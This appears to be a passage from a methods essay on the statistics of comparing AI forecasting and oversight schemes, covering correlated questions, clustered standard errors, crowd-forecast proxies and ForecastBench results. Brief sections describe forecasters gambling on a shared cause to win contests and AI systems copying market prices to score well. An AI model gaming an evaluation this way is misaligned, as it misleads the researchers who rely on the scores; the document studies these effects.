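For 500 questions in 50 clusters of ten, with a within-cluster correlation of r = 0.2, the effective sample size is 500/2.8, or about 179. If the standard deviation of the differences is 0.10, the usual formula, which assumes independent questions, gives a standard error of 0.0045, while the correct one is 0.0075. A researcher who used the smaller figure would find a significant difference between two equally good schemes about 24% of the time, instead of 5%. The minimum detectable difference is 0.021, not the 0.0125 that the usual formula gives.

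New topics add much more information than new questions about old topics:

| Clusters | Questions per cluster | Total questions | Effective number if r = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 500 | 179 |
| 50 | 20 | 1,000 | 208 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 357 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

With 50 topics and a correlation of r = 0.2 between questions on the same topic, the effective number of independent questions cannot exceed 50/0.2 = 250, however many questions the researcher writes about each topic.

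### Shared topics

Bosse and colleagues sorted their 1,499 questions into 12 topics and found that 121 of them, about 8%, concerned diplomacy over the war in Gaza. One was whether a negotiated agreement would free at least ten living hostages, and another was how many aid trucks would collect supplies from the crossings in December. A ceasefire would affect both. It would have less effect on a third question, whether New Zealand would recognise the State of Palestine.

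Even a weak correlation greatly reduces the effective number of questions in a cluster this large. If r were only 0.05 among the Gaza questions, the 121 would be equivalent to about 17 independent ones. If all the other questions were independent, an equally weighted average over the full set would have an effective number of about 1,010, compared with 1,378 if the Gaza questions were left out. The earlier estimate of about 78% power to detect the gain from decomposition with the full set assumed independence. With an effective number of 1,010, the power falls to about 62%.

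Bosse and colleagues also had a language model rate the similarity of 15 random pairs of questions from each topic. It rated 70% of the pairs as completely different and none as duplicates. But the ratings measured whether the questions mentioned the same people and events, not whether one cause could settle both. For example, the set included questions on whether an alliance would win at least 150 seats in the 2025 election in the Indian state of Bihar, and whether Nitish Kumar would be Bihar's chief minister at the end of the year. Those questions were about different things but probably depended on much the same votes.

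Other question sets are more concentrated. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* reports that half of 6,402 ForecastBench questions came from a single database of armed conflicts, and all of those followed one of two templates. Another 509 asked whether a share price would rise, and share prices tend to move with the market.

### One event, several thresholds or dates

Researchers can easily turn one uncertain quantity into several yes/no questions. Metaculus did this in its 2024 tournament for AI forecasters, asking, for example, whether US GDP growth would exceed 2% and whether it would exceed 4%. If growth exceeds 4%, both answers are yes.

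The number of independent questions that a group like this is equivalent to depends on how far apart the thresholds are. Suppose the two schemes' forecasts differ by the same number of points, in the same direction, on three thresholds. If the chances of exceeding the thresholds are 60%, 50% and 40%, the three questions are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. If the chances are 90%, 50% and 10%, they are equivalent to about 2.0.

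Questions about the same event with different deadlines are also correlated. A question about whether the Sentencing Bill would receive Royal Assent by the end of December resolved as no, but the same question with a deadline at the end of January would have resolved as yes, so asking both would have added some information. Forecasting the December question every week would have added much less, because all the forecasts would share one outcome. If one scheme always gave the higher probability, ten weekly forecasts would provide only as much information as one. It is safer to average each scheme's scores over the ten weeks and count the average as one observation.

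### Subquestions of one decomposition

The 500 questions in Bosse and colleagues' decomposition test had roughly 2,000 subquestions. Having both schemes forecast the subquestions too would give a researcher more outcomes to score, but those outcomes would be correlated with the main questions' outcomes. A subquestion is useful in a decomposition because its answer bears on the main question, so the same chance events would partly determine both scores.

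In the Sentencing Bill example, the wording of the three questions affects how correlated they are. If they ask whether the bill will clear the Commons, the Lords and the final agreement by 31 December, with chances of 80%, 60% and 30%, a bill that fails at one step fails at all the later ones. Under the same assumption about the schemes' gaps, the three questions are then worth about 1.5 independent ones. The last question also duplicates the main question.

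If each forecast is instead conditional on the earlier steps succeeding, the chances are 80%, 75% and 50%. Luck at one step then doesn't predict luck at the next, so this source of correlation disappears. However, a forecast is scored only if the bill reaches that step. On average, only 2.4 of the three forecasts would be scored, and in this case the one for the final agreement would not have been.

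Some ForecastBench questions have several dependent parts, such as whether it will rain in both of two cities and whether it will rain in only the first. Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, averaged the Brier scores of the parts so that each question counted once. A researcher can do the same with subquestions, then calculate the standard error from one average score difference per main question.

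### Betting on the shared cause

Correlated questions also reward gambling. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* gives the example of an AI system asked in September 2024 to forecast events in 2025, such as whether the US government will resume collecting student loan payments. Many of the answers depend on the presidential election in November. An honest forecaster decomposes each question by estimating the event's probability under each winner, then averaging the two, weighted by each candidate's chance of winning. A gambler picks one winner and makes every forecast as if that candidate were certain to win.

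In the paper's example, a hidden flip of a fair coin determines whether every later flip has a two-thirds or a one-third chance of heads. An honest forecaster says 50% for every flip, and a gambler says two-thirds.

| Average log score (lower is better) | Flips favour heads | Flips favour tails | Average of the two cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambler | 0.64 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Honest forecaster | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

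The log score is proper, so the honest forecaster scores better on average. But in a single contest with many flips, the gambler wins about half the time, and adding flips makes the wrong conclusion look more certain. With 500 flips, a paired test that treated them as independent would find the gambler significantly better in nearly half of all contests.

Contests that pay only the top few places encourage this, as Sempere and Lawsen (2021) pointed out about Metaculus tournaments in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*. Developers of an oversight scheme could produce the same effect unintentionally. If they test many versions and some are overconfident about the election, the version that scores best will probably be one that happened to favour the actual winner. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* leaves open whether current AI models gamble like this,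 because doing so requires consistent bets across related questions and the models are not very consistent.

It proposes testing forecasters over several separate periods, with a new forecasting date for each. Changing only the resolution dates isn't enough, since questions about spring and autumn 2025 would both depend on the election if the forecasts were all made in September 2024. In the coin example, a gambler facing two hidden coins has to guess both correctly to finish ahead, which cuts her chance from about a half to a quarter, and a third hidden coin cuts it to an eighth. However, a pandemic could affect questions in almost every category. Testing AI models on past events also requires questions that resolved after their training data ended, and the period these questions can come from is shrinking as developers release models sooner after the data ends.

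### Clustered standard errors

Miller recommends a standard error that allows for clusters. The researcher subtracts the overall average from each paired difference, adds up the results within each cluster, and squares each cluster's total. To get the clustered standard error, the researcher then adds up those squares, takes the square root, and divides by the number of questions.

Suppose two questions depend on one election and two on another, and the paired differences are −0.11 and −0.11 for the first election and +0.09 and +0.09 for the second. The average is −0.01, so the deviations are −0.10, −0.10, +0.10 and +0.10. The ordinary standard error is √(4 × 0.10²)/4 = 0.05. The cluster totals are −0.20 and +0.20, so the clustered standard error is √(2 × 0.20²)/4 = 0.071, the same as two independent questions would give.

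The correction can be large. DROP, a reading-comprehension test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Miller found that the clustered standard error of an Anthropic model's DROP score was three times the ordinary one, so the score was about as precise as one from 1,000 independent questions. On a test that repeats each maths problem in several languages, the ratio was 1.9. Both ratios are for a single model's score, and the ratio for a paired difference could be larger or smaller.

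The method estimates the correlation from the data, so the researcher doesn't have to guess r. It assumes that the clusters the researcher chooses are independent of each other, which using Bosse and colleagues' topics as clusters would not guarantee. A US government shutdown halted the data collection that one of their questions relied on. The same shutdown could also have delayed official measles counts, which they placed under government, and corn estimates, which they placed under markets.

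Clustered standard errors also become unreliable, and usually too small, when there are few clusters. With 12 topics, a researcher should raise the significance threshold from 1.96 to at least 2.20 standard errors, and even that may not be enough when one topic has 337 questions and another has 29. A pilot study to estimate the noise should include whole clusters, as Miller advises, because single questions from different clusters would not show the correlation within each cluster.

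### Resampling whole clusters

The bootstrap, the random redrawing of questions that Bosse and colleagues used, can also allow for correlation if the researcher redraws whole clusters instead of single questions. All the questions about Gaza, for example, then enter or leave the sample together. This method relies on the same assumptions as clustered standard errors and also needs many clusters, but it works for measures that are not simple averages, such as the Brier Index.

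If Bosse and colleagues redrew questions one at a time, as a standard bootstrap does, they treated about 40 questions about Gaza as independent. In the worse case of 50 clusters of ten questions, with a correlation of 0.2 within each cluster, redrawing whole clusters would lower the share of draws in which the decomposed forecasts did better from 94.4% to about 83%.

### Question weights

Clustered standard errors widen the error bars but don't change the average, so a topic with 121 questions still has 121 times the influence of a topic with one. Weighting the questions changes the average and can reduce that influence. In the Gaza example with r = 0.05, giving each Gaza question a weight of 1/7 would raise the effective number of questions from 1,010 to about 1,395, slightly more than leaving those questions out would.

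Metaculus proposed a set of weights for its AI tournaments in 2024. An independent question has a weight of 1. If Metaculus repeats a question, the repeat gets a weight of 1/2, the next repeat 1/3, and so on. In a group of N logically related questions, such as several thresholds for one quantity, each question gets

log₂(N + 1)/(N + 1).

Three thresholds therefore get 0.5 each, or 1.5 in total, which lies between the 1.2 and 2.0 calculated earlier. Metaculus uses the total weight in place of the number of questions when it calculates a standard error. If the total is read as an effective number of questions, the formula implies a correlation of 0.89 within a pair, 0.50 within a group of three and 0.30 within a group of six. Metaculus says only that the formula is reasonable for small groups.

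The weights changed the 2024 rankings a lot. One AI forecaster rose from 13th to 6th, partly because it had done badly on three related questions about geomagnetic storms, which together now counted as 1.5 questions. Another fell from 18th to 36th, although it had answered more than 100 questions. Metaculus took these changes as a sign of how much noise remained.

According to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, in the first months of 2026 Metaculus weighted some of the questions that only AI systems answered. Without the weights, the only change in the top ten would have been a swap between 8th and 10th place. Metaculus compared AI systems with its professional forecasters on 99 questions, which it drew at random from each week's questions and gave a weight of 1 each. A year earlier, according to its *Q1 AI Benchmarking Results*, it had picked such questions by hand to avoid correlated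 outcomes. The 2026 comparison found no significant difference between the AI systems and the professionals, and allowing for any remaining positive correlation would only make that result less certain.

Metaculus admits that the weights are partly subjective and don't capture every correlation between questions. A researcher should at least set the weights before any question resolves. No single set of weights suits every comparison, because the correlation between paired differences depends on which two schemes are being compared. Three questions may deserve full weight in one comparison, where the schemes disagree on them in different directions, and much less in another.

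### Removing duplicates

Bosse and colleagues removed duplicates by converting each question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, grouping questions with similar lists, and having a language model check each group for true duplicates. This removes questions that ask the same thing in different words, but not questions that share a cause. For example, the set still included questions on whether Blue Origin's New Glenn rocket would fly a second orbital mission by the end of 2025 and whether it would launch NASA's ESCAPADE mission by then. If ESCAPADE was on the second flight, one launch would settle both questions.

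They also tried to prevent the problem earlier by telling the agents proposing questions to make their questions "maximally independent", so that forecasters couldn't bet on a few shared causes. But that instruction applied to each agent separately, and each agent worked from its own news article or company report. Hundreds of agents could therefore each propose a sensible set of questions and still ask about the same war.

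### Correlated forecasters

Correlation between forecasters is separate from correlation between questions. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, had GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini forecast 568 Metaculus questions, found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, and concluded that consulting all three is only slightly more informative than consulting one. The 0.77 overstates how alike the models' mistakes are, because Spiro measured each error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for all three models. Errors measured this way would be correlated even if the models' own mistakes were unrelated.

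Errors that two schemes share on the same question largely cancel in a paired test, so they make the test more sensitive and don't reduce the effective number of questions. But a researcher can overstate the evidence by treating several similar forecasters as independent. In spring 2026, Metaculus ran eight pairs of AI forecasters that differed in how much reasoning the model did before answering, and the version that reasoned more won in all eight. If each pair were an independent coin flip, the chance of that would be 0.4%. Metaculus notes that the comparisons were not fully independent because all the pairs answered the same questions. A few surprising outcomes that happened to favour forecasts made with more reasoning could have helped the version that reasoned more in all eight pairs. A safer test would average the eight score differences on each question, then calculate the standard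 error from the variation between questions or between clusters of questions.

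## Can a later crowd forecast replace the outcome?

Scoring two schemes against a later crowd forecast instead of the outcomes can take far fewer questions. In a favourable case, the number needed to detect a ten-point error falls from 785 to about 126. But this depends on the crowd being right on average. If the crowd leans a few points towards the worse scheme, that scheme will score better, and adding questions will make the wrong result look more certain.

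According to *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, the gold standard is still to collect forecasts on open questions, wait for them to resolve and then score them. The wait can be very long. *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules* (Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of whether people will have travelled to Mars by 2030. A crowd proxy, meaning a later crowd or market probability used in place of the outcome, gives a provisional answer sooner.

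Suppose, with another made-up number, that a prediction market put the Sentencing Bill's chances at 10% on 1 December. Scored against that price, the holistic forecast of 0.40 gets (0.40 − 0.10)² = 0.09 and the decomposed forecast of 0.30 gets 0.04. The decomposed forecast is therefore ahead by 0.05 a month before the deadline, compared with 0.07 once the question resolved.

### How the noise falls

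For forecasts a and b, the paired difference in Brier score is

(a − x)² − (b − x)² = a² − b² − 2(a − b)x,

where x is either the outcome (0 or 1) or the later crowd forecast, c. Since x isn't squared on the right-hand side, the expected difference depends only on the average value of x. If the crowd forecast averages out to the true probability p, the expected difference is the same as with outcomes. The variance of the difference is 4(a − b)² times the variance of x, so a stand-in that varies less than the outcome makes the comparison less noisy.

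A calibrated crowd always varies less. If events to which the crowd gives 70% happen 70% of the time, and likewise for every other forecast, the variance of the outcome splits into two parts:

p(1 − p) = variance of c + average of c(1 − c).

Luck in the outcome comes both from news that moves the crowd after the schemes make their forecasts and from the uncertainty that remains when the researcher looks up the crowd forecast. The crowd forecast contains only the first kind of luck.

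Suppose the true probability is 0.5 and the crowd's later forecast, c, is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.7. The outcome's variance of 0.25 is then the variance of c, 0.2² = 0.04, plus the remaining uncertainty, 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. If one scheme forecasts 0.5 and the other 0.6, scoring them against c instead of the outcome reduces the standard deviation of the paired difference from 0.10 to 0.04, while the average difference stays at 0.01. The sample-size formula gives 126 questions instead of 785.

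| Later crowd forecast | Variance of c | Questions to detect a ten-point error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 or 0.6 | 0.01 | 31 |
| 0.3 or 0.7 | 0.04 | 126 |
| 0.2 or 0.8 | 0.09 | 283 |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 0.16 | 502 |
| 0 or 1 (resolved) | 0.25 | 785 |

The log score works the same way if the researcher averages the scores for yes and no, weighted by the crowd's probabilities, which gives −c ln q − (1 − c) ln(1 − q). Correlated questions are still a problem, because one piece of news can shift the crowd's forecasts on all of them.

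According to the table, the researcher should look up the crowd forecast as soon as possible, because each piece of news adds noise. But a crowd asked on the same day as the schemes may share their mistakes, and waiting gives it a chance to correct them using later news.

### A crowd that is wrong

Suppose the crowd's average forecast is p + d instead of p. Putting that into the formula shifts the expected difference between schemes a and b by

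−2d(a − b).

If the true probability is 0.5, a decomposed forecast of 0.5 scores better against outcomes than a holistic forecast of 0.6, by 0.01 on average. If the crowd averages 0.56, its error d is 0.06, and scoring against the crowd instead shifts the difference by −2 × 0.06 × (−0.1) = 0.012 in favour of the holistic forecast. The holistic forecast then scores better by 0.002, although it is further from the true probability, because 0.56 is closer to 0.6 than to 0.5.

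A larger study is more likely to favor the worse scheme. If the crowd forecast has the same spread as before (a standard deviation of 0.2), the holistic forecast finishes ahead in 71% of studies with 126 questions and 92% of studies with 785. With 3,140 questions, a study has an 80% chance of finding the worse scheme significantly better.

A bias in the crowd forecast reverses the result when it is toward the imperfect scheme and exceeds half the gap between that scheme and a perfect one. The crowd therefore has to be more accurate when the schemes are closer. With a ten-point gap, a bias of more than five points reverses the result, and with a five-point gap, more than two and a half points is enough.

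Crowd errors do little harm, however, if they are unrelated to the schemes' disagreement. Suppose the crowd is six points too high on half the questions and six points too low on the other half, regardless of which scheme gave the higher forecast. The shifts then cancel on average, and the study needs about 137 questions instead of 126. Errors that the crowd shares with one of the schemes do more harm. An AI agent that looks up the market price while researching a question will share many of the market's errors, so a scheme whose agents check the price less often will appear worse for that reason alone.

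### Proper proxy scoring

Witkowski and colleagues proved that the squared distance between a forecast and a proxy for the outcome is a strictly proper score exactly when the proxy is unbiased, meaning that its expected value equals the true probability. Individual proxy values can all differ from that probability. The outcome itself is an unbiased proxy, because it is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so its expected value is p.

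Finding an unbiased proxy is harder. They used a crowd forecast that they had pushed away from 50%, because the plain average of many forecasts tends to be too cautious. Their example is a coin that lands heads either 80% or 20% of the time, each equally likely. Two people each flip it once in private, and then each forecasts the next flip. Someone who saw heads should say 68%. If both saw heads, their average is still 68%, but anyone who knew about both flips would say 76%. If both had seen the same flip, 68% would be right, so the size of the correction depends on how much information the forecasters share. Witkowski and colleagues replaced each average forecast y with

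y²/(y² + (1 − y)²),

which turns 60% into about 69%.

They tested this on data from the Good Judgment Project, the tournament that identified the superforecasters. After filtering, they had 426 forecasters and 98 questions, and used each person's average forecast from a question's first week. For each of the 210 pairs of people with at least 60 questions in common, they tried to identify the better forecaster using between 1 and 30 questions. They scored the forecasts against outcomes in one method and against the crowd in the other, then checked each verdict against outcomes on 30 different questions.

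The crowd method did slightly better with up to four questions, when a few surprising outcomes can easily mislead, but worse with five or more. After allowing for noise in the check itself, Witkowski and colleagues estimated that 30 questions identified the better forecaster about 82% of the time using outcomes and 73% using the crowd forecast. The crowd method's accuracy also seemed to be levelling off as questions were added, which they took as a sign that the crowd forecast was a biased proxy.

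The proxy was an average of forecasts from the same first week, so it could not reflect later news. A later crowd forecast might have done better. But these forecasters differed enough for 30 outcomes to separate most pairs. A bias that misleads when comparing such different forecasters could mislead more often when comparing two similar oversight schemes.

### Other ways to score without outcomes

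Liu, Wang and Chen, in *Surrogate Scoring Rules*, start from a noisy answer key instead of an unbiased probability, and correct for its errors. Suppose the key says yes or no and is wrong 10% of the time, whatever the true answer. If D₁ and D₀ are the paired differences for a yes and a no, the researcher can replace them with

(0.9D₁ − 0.1D₀)/0.8 when the key says yes, and (0.9D₀ − 0.1D₁)/0.8 when it says no.

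The mistakes then cancel on average. For forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6 and a true probability of 0.5, the corrected average is 0.01, the same as with true outcomes. The method therefore makes up for missing outcomes, but it raises the standard deviation from 0.10 to 0.125, which raises the number of questions needed from 785 to about 1,230.

In practice, nobody knows the key's error rates. Liu and colleagues use a randomly chosen forecaster's report as the key and estimate its error rates from everyone's reports. Their theory assumes that the questions are independent and similar in advance, such as whether various studies from one journal will replicate, and that forecasters' information is independent given the answer. On 14 sets of human forecasts, their scores reflected true accuracy better than scores from other methods that need no outcomes. A mixed set of questions about world events fits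 the first assumption poorly, and AI models that read the same news probably violate the second.

Reciprocal scoring, which Ezra Karger, Philip Tetlock and two colleagues proposed in 2021, is for questions that may never resolve. The organiser splits skilled forecasters into two groups and scores each on how well it predicts the other group's median forecast. If the groups can't communicate, a forecaster's best guess about what careful people in the other group will conclude is often their own honest answer. But a forecaster who knows something the other group has missed scores better by leaving it out of their forecast. Two groups of AI models could also agree closely because they make the same mistakes.

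Himmelstein, Budescu and Ho, in *Proxy Scores as a Real Time Forecaster Evaluation Tool*, tested crowd-based scores on 175 people who forecast the same events in five rounds, three weeks apart. The questions covered the economy, US politics and Covid-19 in late 2020. One score was the squared distance to the crowd. The other was the expected Brier score, the average of the scores for each possible outcome, weighted by the crowd's probabilities. For a yes/no question with forecast f, the second is

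(f − c)² + c(1 − c).

The extra term doesn't depend on the forecast, so the two scores always give the same paired difference.

Expected and actual Brier scores correlated at 0.56 for single forecasts and 0.66 for each person's overall average. When Himmelstein and colleagues split the questions in two, expected scores on one half predicted actual scores on the other almost as well as actual scores on the first half did. In later rounds, the person with the best expected score so far was about as accurate as the average of a much larger group.

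Most of the benefit of crowd scores came from screening out people who made large errors. The scores were worse at separating good forecasters from each other, and the researchers thought there may have been too few questions. Two oversight schemes built on current AI models are more like two good forecasters, so crowd scores are better suited to discarding a broken scheme than to choosing between two working ones.

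### ForecastBench's market questions

ForecastBench takes about half of its questions from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and many of them stay open for months. In *ForecastBench*, Karger, Bastani and colleagues (2025) originally scored forecasts on these questions, until they resolved, by the squared distance from the previous day's crowd forecast. They considered the crowd forecast a good estimate because crowds tend towards the truth as the resolution date approaches. After a question resolved, they replaced this score with an ordinary Brier score.

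This provisional score can rank forecasters in the wrong order. Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.8 and the crowd stays at 0.5. Until the question resolves, a forecaster who copies the crowd scores 0, while one who says 0.8 scores 0.09. After resolution, the copier's expected score is 0.25 and the better forecaster's is 0.16. If the crowd is calibrated, everyone's expected score also rises by c(1 − c) when a question resolves, so averages are comparable only if the forecasters have the same mix of open and resolved questions.

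ForecastBench also showed some of its AI models the market price from the day the organisers built the question set, ten days before forecasts were due. In the first results, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a Brier score of 0.107 on market questions with the price and 0.133 without it, using the same prompt. GPT-4.5, a later model, mostly repeated the price. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) reports a correlation of 0.994 between its forecasts and the prices. It gave the exact price on 26 of 122 questions.

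In August 2026, Dominus (*The Copier Line*) calculated the score a forecaster would get on resolved market questions by submitting the price unchanged. The table gives scores on the Brier Index, a 0-to-100 scale where higher is better, after ForecastBench's adjustment for difficulty.

| Forecaster | Brier Index on market questions |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own AI models, without the price | 51.5 |
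| ForecastBench's own AI models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Copying the price given in the prompt | 70.9 |
| Copying the price on the day forecasts were due | 72.3 |
| Superforecaster median, July 2024 | 75.6 |
| Cassi, the top AI system | 76.6 |

ForecastBench's own models scored about 16 points better when they saw the market price, but they would have done better still by copying it exactly. Of the 273 leaderboard entries, 204 scored no better than copying the price would have. Dominus also tested 527 sets of forecasts against the market and found that, after correcting for the number of tests, 442 were significantly worse and none were significantly better.

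The last comparison is slightly unfair to the forecasters. Dominus describes the 442 as doing worse than the price they were given, but the test uses the difficulty-adjusted score, which compares forecasts with the price on the due date. That price was ten days newer and more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.0767 versus 0.0843 for the older price on 3,175 questions. Some of the 442 might not be significantly worse than the older price.

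The criticism is right that a high market score is weak evidence of independent forecasting ability, since a forecaster can get 70.9 by copying the market price. But on resolved questions, the scoring doesn't favour copying over better judgment, because the score depends on the outcome and the difficulty adjustment is the same whatever the forecast. Copying helps only forecasters who can't improve on the price. On open questions, the original method could reward copying even by forecasters who can.

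Forecasts close to the market price also don't prove that a system copied it. One anonymous entry among the top 30 came within half a percentage point of the price on 67% of questions. But half of the market questions had prices within five points of 0% or 100%, where two independent forecasters would often agree closely. A researcher comparing oversight schemes can show how well copying alone would score by adding a third entry that repeats the market price, since improvements over that entry can't come from copying.

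### AI systems, crowds and superforecasters

Whether a crowd can judge an oversight scheme well enough depends on whether the scheme forecasts better than the crowd, and the best AI systems may now do so. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that an AI system, Cassi, had ranked above the superforecaster median on market questions for the first time. Cassi generates subquestions, searches for each, and then combines several models' forecasts, so it is partly a decomposition scheme itself.

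Cassi's lead over the superforecasters is far too small to show that it forecasts better. Cassi beat the due-date price by 0.022 on the Brier score and the superforecasters beat it by 0.017, according to Dominus. The 95% confidence intervals imply a standard error of about 0.009 for each, so the 0.005 gap between them has a standard error of about 0.012. Detecting a gap that small with 80% power would take roughly 50 times as many questions. The Forecasting Research Institute says its results fit parity better than an AI lead.

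The comparison is also indirect, because the superforecasters made their forecasts in July 2024 and AI systems have answered different questions since then. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that this compares improving systems with two-year-old forecasts from people who worked largely alone. The objection about age is fair, and the Forecasting Research Institute plans a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. The objection about working alone is only partly right, because Karger and colleagues report that halfway through the nine-day exercise, the superforecasters could see one another's forecasts and discuss each question.

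Scores published in different months also need care when compared. In April 2026, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* gave the superforecasters 80.3 on market questions and the best AI system 75.8. By August the superforecasters' score was 75.6, although their forecasts hadn't changed. The average market question had become harder, which lowered everyone's index alike. That change alone couldn't have put an AI system ahead, because it preserves the forecasters' order.

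Other comparisons are less favourable to AI. *AI forecasting in 2026* lists four quarterly Metaculus tournaments between mid-2024 and mid-2025 in which professional forecasters beat AI systems, three times by a significant margin. But in spring 2026, Metaculus found no significant difference between the two groups. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, from July 2026, estimated that the best people were still slightly ahead and expected parity in about six months.

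Most AI systems still add little information to the market price. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* estimated how much leading models' forecasts improve on a market price across 25 ForecastBench rounds. The improvement was close to zero and did not grow with newer models. Superforecasters' improvement was more than ten times as large in the one human round available. The preprint comes from a company that builds forecasting systems and so has an interest in reporting such a gap. Murphy similarly found, on 400 past questions, that his own agent was the only AI method to significantly beat a simple baseline built from crowd forecasts.

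AI systems can rely on markets even when nobody gives them a price. Good Judgment describes a *Financial Times* test on US interest rate decisions, in which an AI forecaster matched the market but did not beat it. For one meeting, the AI explained that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". A scheme that relied on markets in this way would look excellent when scored against a later market price.

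### Schemes that are better than the crowd

Scoring against a later crowd forecast can favour the worse scheme. Suppose one scheme copies today's crowd forecast of 0.5 and the other gives the true probability, 0.8. If the later crowd forecast averages 0.6, the copier is 0.1 away and the better scheme 0.2, so the copier wins by 0.03 in squared error. If it averages 0.7, the better scheme wins by 0.03. The better scheme wins only if the crowd moves more than halfway from its current forecast to the true probability.

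The ForecastBench results suggest how large such gaps can be. The superforecasters' median beat the market price by 0.0173 in Brier score on 57 questions. If that difference reflects skill rather than luck, the price's average squared distance from the true probability exceeded theirs by the same amount, because chance adds equally to both expected scores. The price would then have been off by at least √0.0173, or about 13 percentage points, on a typical question. At the bottom of the 95% confidence interval, where the advantage is 0.0016, it would have been off by at least 4 points. Errors of this size could reverse many comparisons between similar schemes if they consistently favored one scheme.

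This is a particular problem for oversight, because a crowd forecast consists mostly of judgments people reached without the scheme's help, so scoring against it rewards a scheme for reproducing what people already believe. If a debate between two AI systems led a judge to see something the crowd had overlooked, the debate would score worse for it. The proxy is most trustworthy for weak schemes, whose errors are much larger than the crowd's.

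### Checking against resolved questions

Some questions resolve sooner than others, and the researcher can use them to estimate the crowd's bias. On each resolved question, the difference scored against the outcome o, minus the difference scored against the crowd, is

−2(a − b)(o − c).

Adding the average of these values to the crowd-based result removes the bias, whatever its cause. In the example with forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6 and a crowd at 0.56, the correction averages −0.012, which changes the result from a false lead of 0.002 for the holistic scheme to the true lead of 0.010 for the decomposed scheme.

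The correction is noisy, because it brings back the uncertainty that the crowd forecast had left out. In the example, the correction's standard deviation on a single question is 2 × 0.1 × √0.21, or about 0.092. With 200 resolved questions, the 95% margin of error is about 0.013, which is larger than the bias the researcher is looking for. Detecting that bias with 80% power would take about 460 resolved questions.

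A researcher who doesn't trust the crowd at all and always applies the correction would need at least 659 resolved questions to detect the ten-point error, however many unresolved questions the study added. With no crowd forecasts, the study would need 785. The reduction is only 16% because the crowd's movement accounts for 0.04 of the total variance of 0.25. If the crowd had moved to 0.1 or 0.9 instead, the minimum would be about 283. Crowd forecasts from close to the deadline are therefore the most useful when a study corrects for bias, though early ones give the least noise when it doesn't.

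Most of the drop from 785 questions to 126 comes from assuming that the crowd is unbiased. A small subset of resolved questions can reveal a large bias, such as 20 points towards one scheme, but it can't confirm that the bias is small enough to separate two similar schemes. Thousands of past market questions can show whether a crowd is well calibrated in general, but they can't show whether its errors lean towards a particular scheme unless the researcher runs both schemes on past events and accepts the risk that the AI already knows the answers.

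The resolved questions must also be representative. On 1 December, the question about the Sentencing Bill could have resolved as yes if the bill had already become law, but it couldn't resolve as no until the end of the month. A subset of the questions resolved by then would contain too many yeses and favour the scheme with the higher forecasts. The researcher can avoid this by using scheduled deadlines to choose the subset in advance, then waiting until every deadline in it has passed.

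Even then, a crowd that does well on questions about next month may do badly on questions about 2030. Good Judgment noted in April 2026 that only a fraction of ForecastBench's questions had resolved, and that most of those had short deadlines. A proxy would save the most time on long-term questions, but nobody can yet check how well it works on them.

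## How can a study get more power from the same questions?

A study can't remove the luck in its outcomes, but it can remove much of the other noise in a comparison between two schemes. For example, if an AI scheme's forecasts vary a lot from run to run, running each scheme five times on every question can halve the number of questions needed. Each way of gaining power also carries a risk, usually that the study measures something slightly different.

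### The same evidence for both schemes

If two AI schemes do their own web research, part of the gap between their forecasts comes from differences in what they found. Suppose their forecasts would differ by five percentage points on the same evidence, and separate research adds a random gap with a standard deviation of ten points. For events with a 50% chance, the variance of the paired difference is about the average squared gap, so it rises from 0.0025 to 0.0125. The study then needs five times as many questions as it would if both schemes used the same evidence.

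Bosse and colleagues kept the research separate from the forecasting, which makes evidence easy to share. It also let them test Gemini 3 Pro on research that GPT-5 had finished weeks before Google released Gemini 3 Pro. They told each model that the current date was the research date. However, a newer model may have learned some of the outcomes in training.

Giving both schemes the same evidence also changes what the study measures. Decomposition may help mainly because subquestions lead the agent to look for different evidence, and sharing removes that advantage. A researcher who wants to compare the whole procedures can run a separate search for each scheme, with the same budget on the same day, and accept the extra noise. A researcher who wants to test only whether splitting up the judgment helps can pool the research on the main question and the subquestions, then give all of it to both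 schemes.

### Repeated runs

Miller extends the sample-size formula to cover repeated runs. With K_A runs of scheme A and K_B runs of scheme B on each question, the number of questions is

n = 7.85 × (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B)/d².

Here σ_A² and σ_B² measure how much each scheme's score varies between runs on the same question, and ω² measures how much the difference between their average scores varies from question to question. Repeated runs shrink only the σ² terms. In Miller's example, which has 198 questions with right and wrong answers, going from one run per question to ten lowers the minimum detectable difference from 13.2 percentage points to 7.5, and unlimited runs would lower it only to 6.6.

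The gain from repeating questions depends on how much the forecasts vary between runs. Repeats can't reduce the luck in a question's outcome, because every run shares that outcome. The table starts from the 1,550 questions that Bosse and colleagues' decomposition test needed, and assumes that both schemes' forecasts vary by the same amount.

| Scatter between runs | One run each | Five runs each | Unlimited runs |
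|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 1,550 | 1,340 | 1,290 |
| 10 points | 1,550 | 740 | 530 |

Each run should repeat the whole procedure, including writing the subquestions. Repeating only the final step leaves the randomness of the earlier steps in place.

The researcher should also average the scores of repeated runs, not the forecasts. If two runs give 0.3 and 0.5 and the event doesn't happen, their Brier scores are 0.09 and 0.25, an average of 0.17. Averaging the forecasts first gives 0.4, which scores 0.16. Averaging forecasts creates a different, slightly better scheme, and it helps a scheme with noisier runs more. It makes sense only if people will use the scheme that way, and then both schemes should get the same number of runs.

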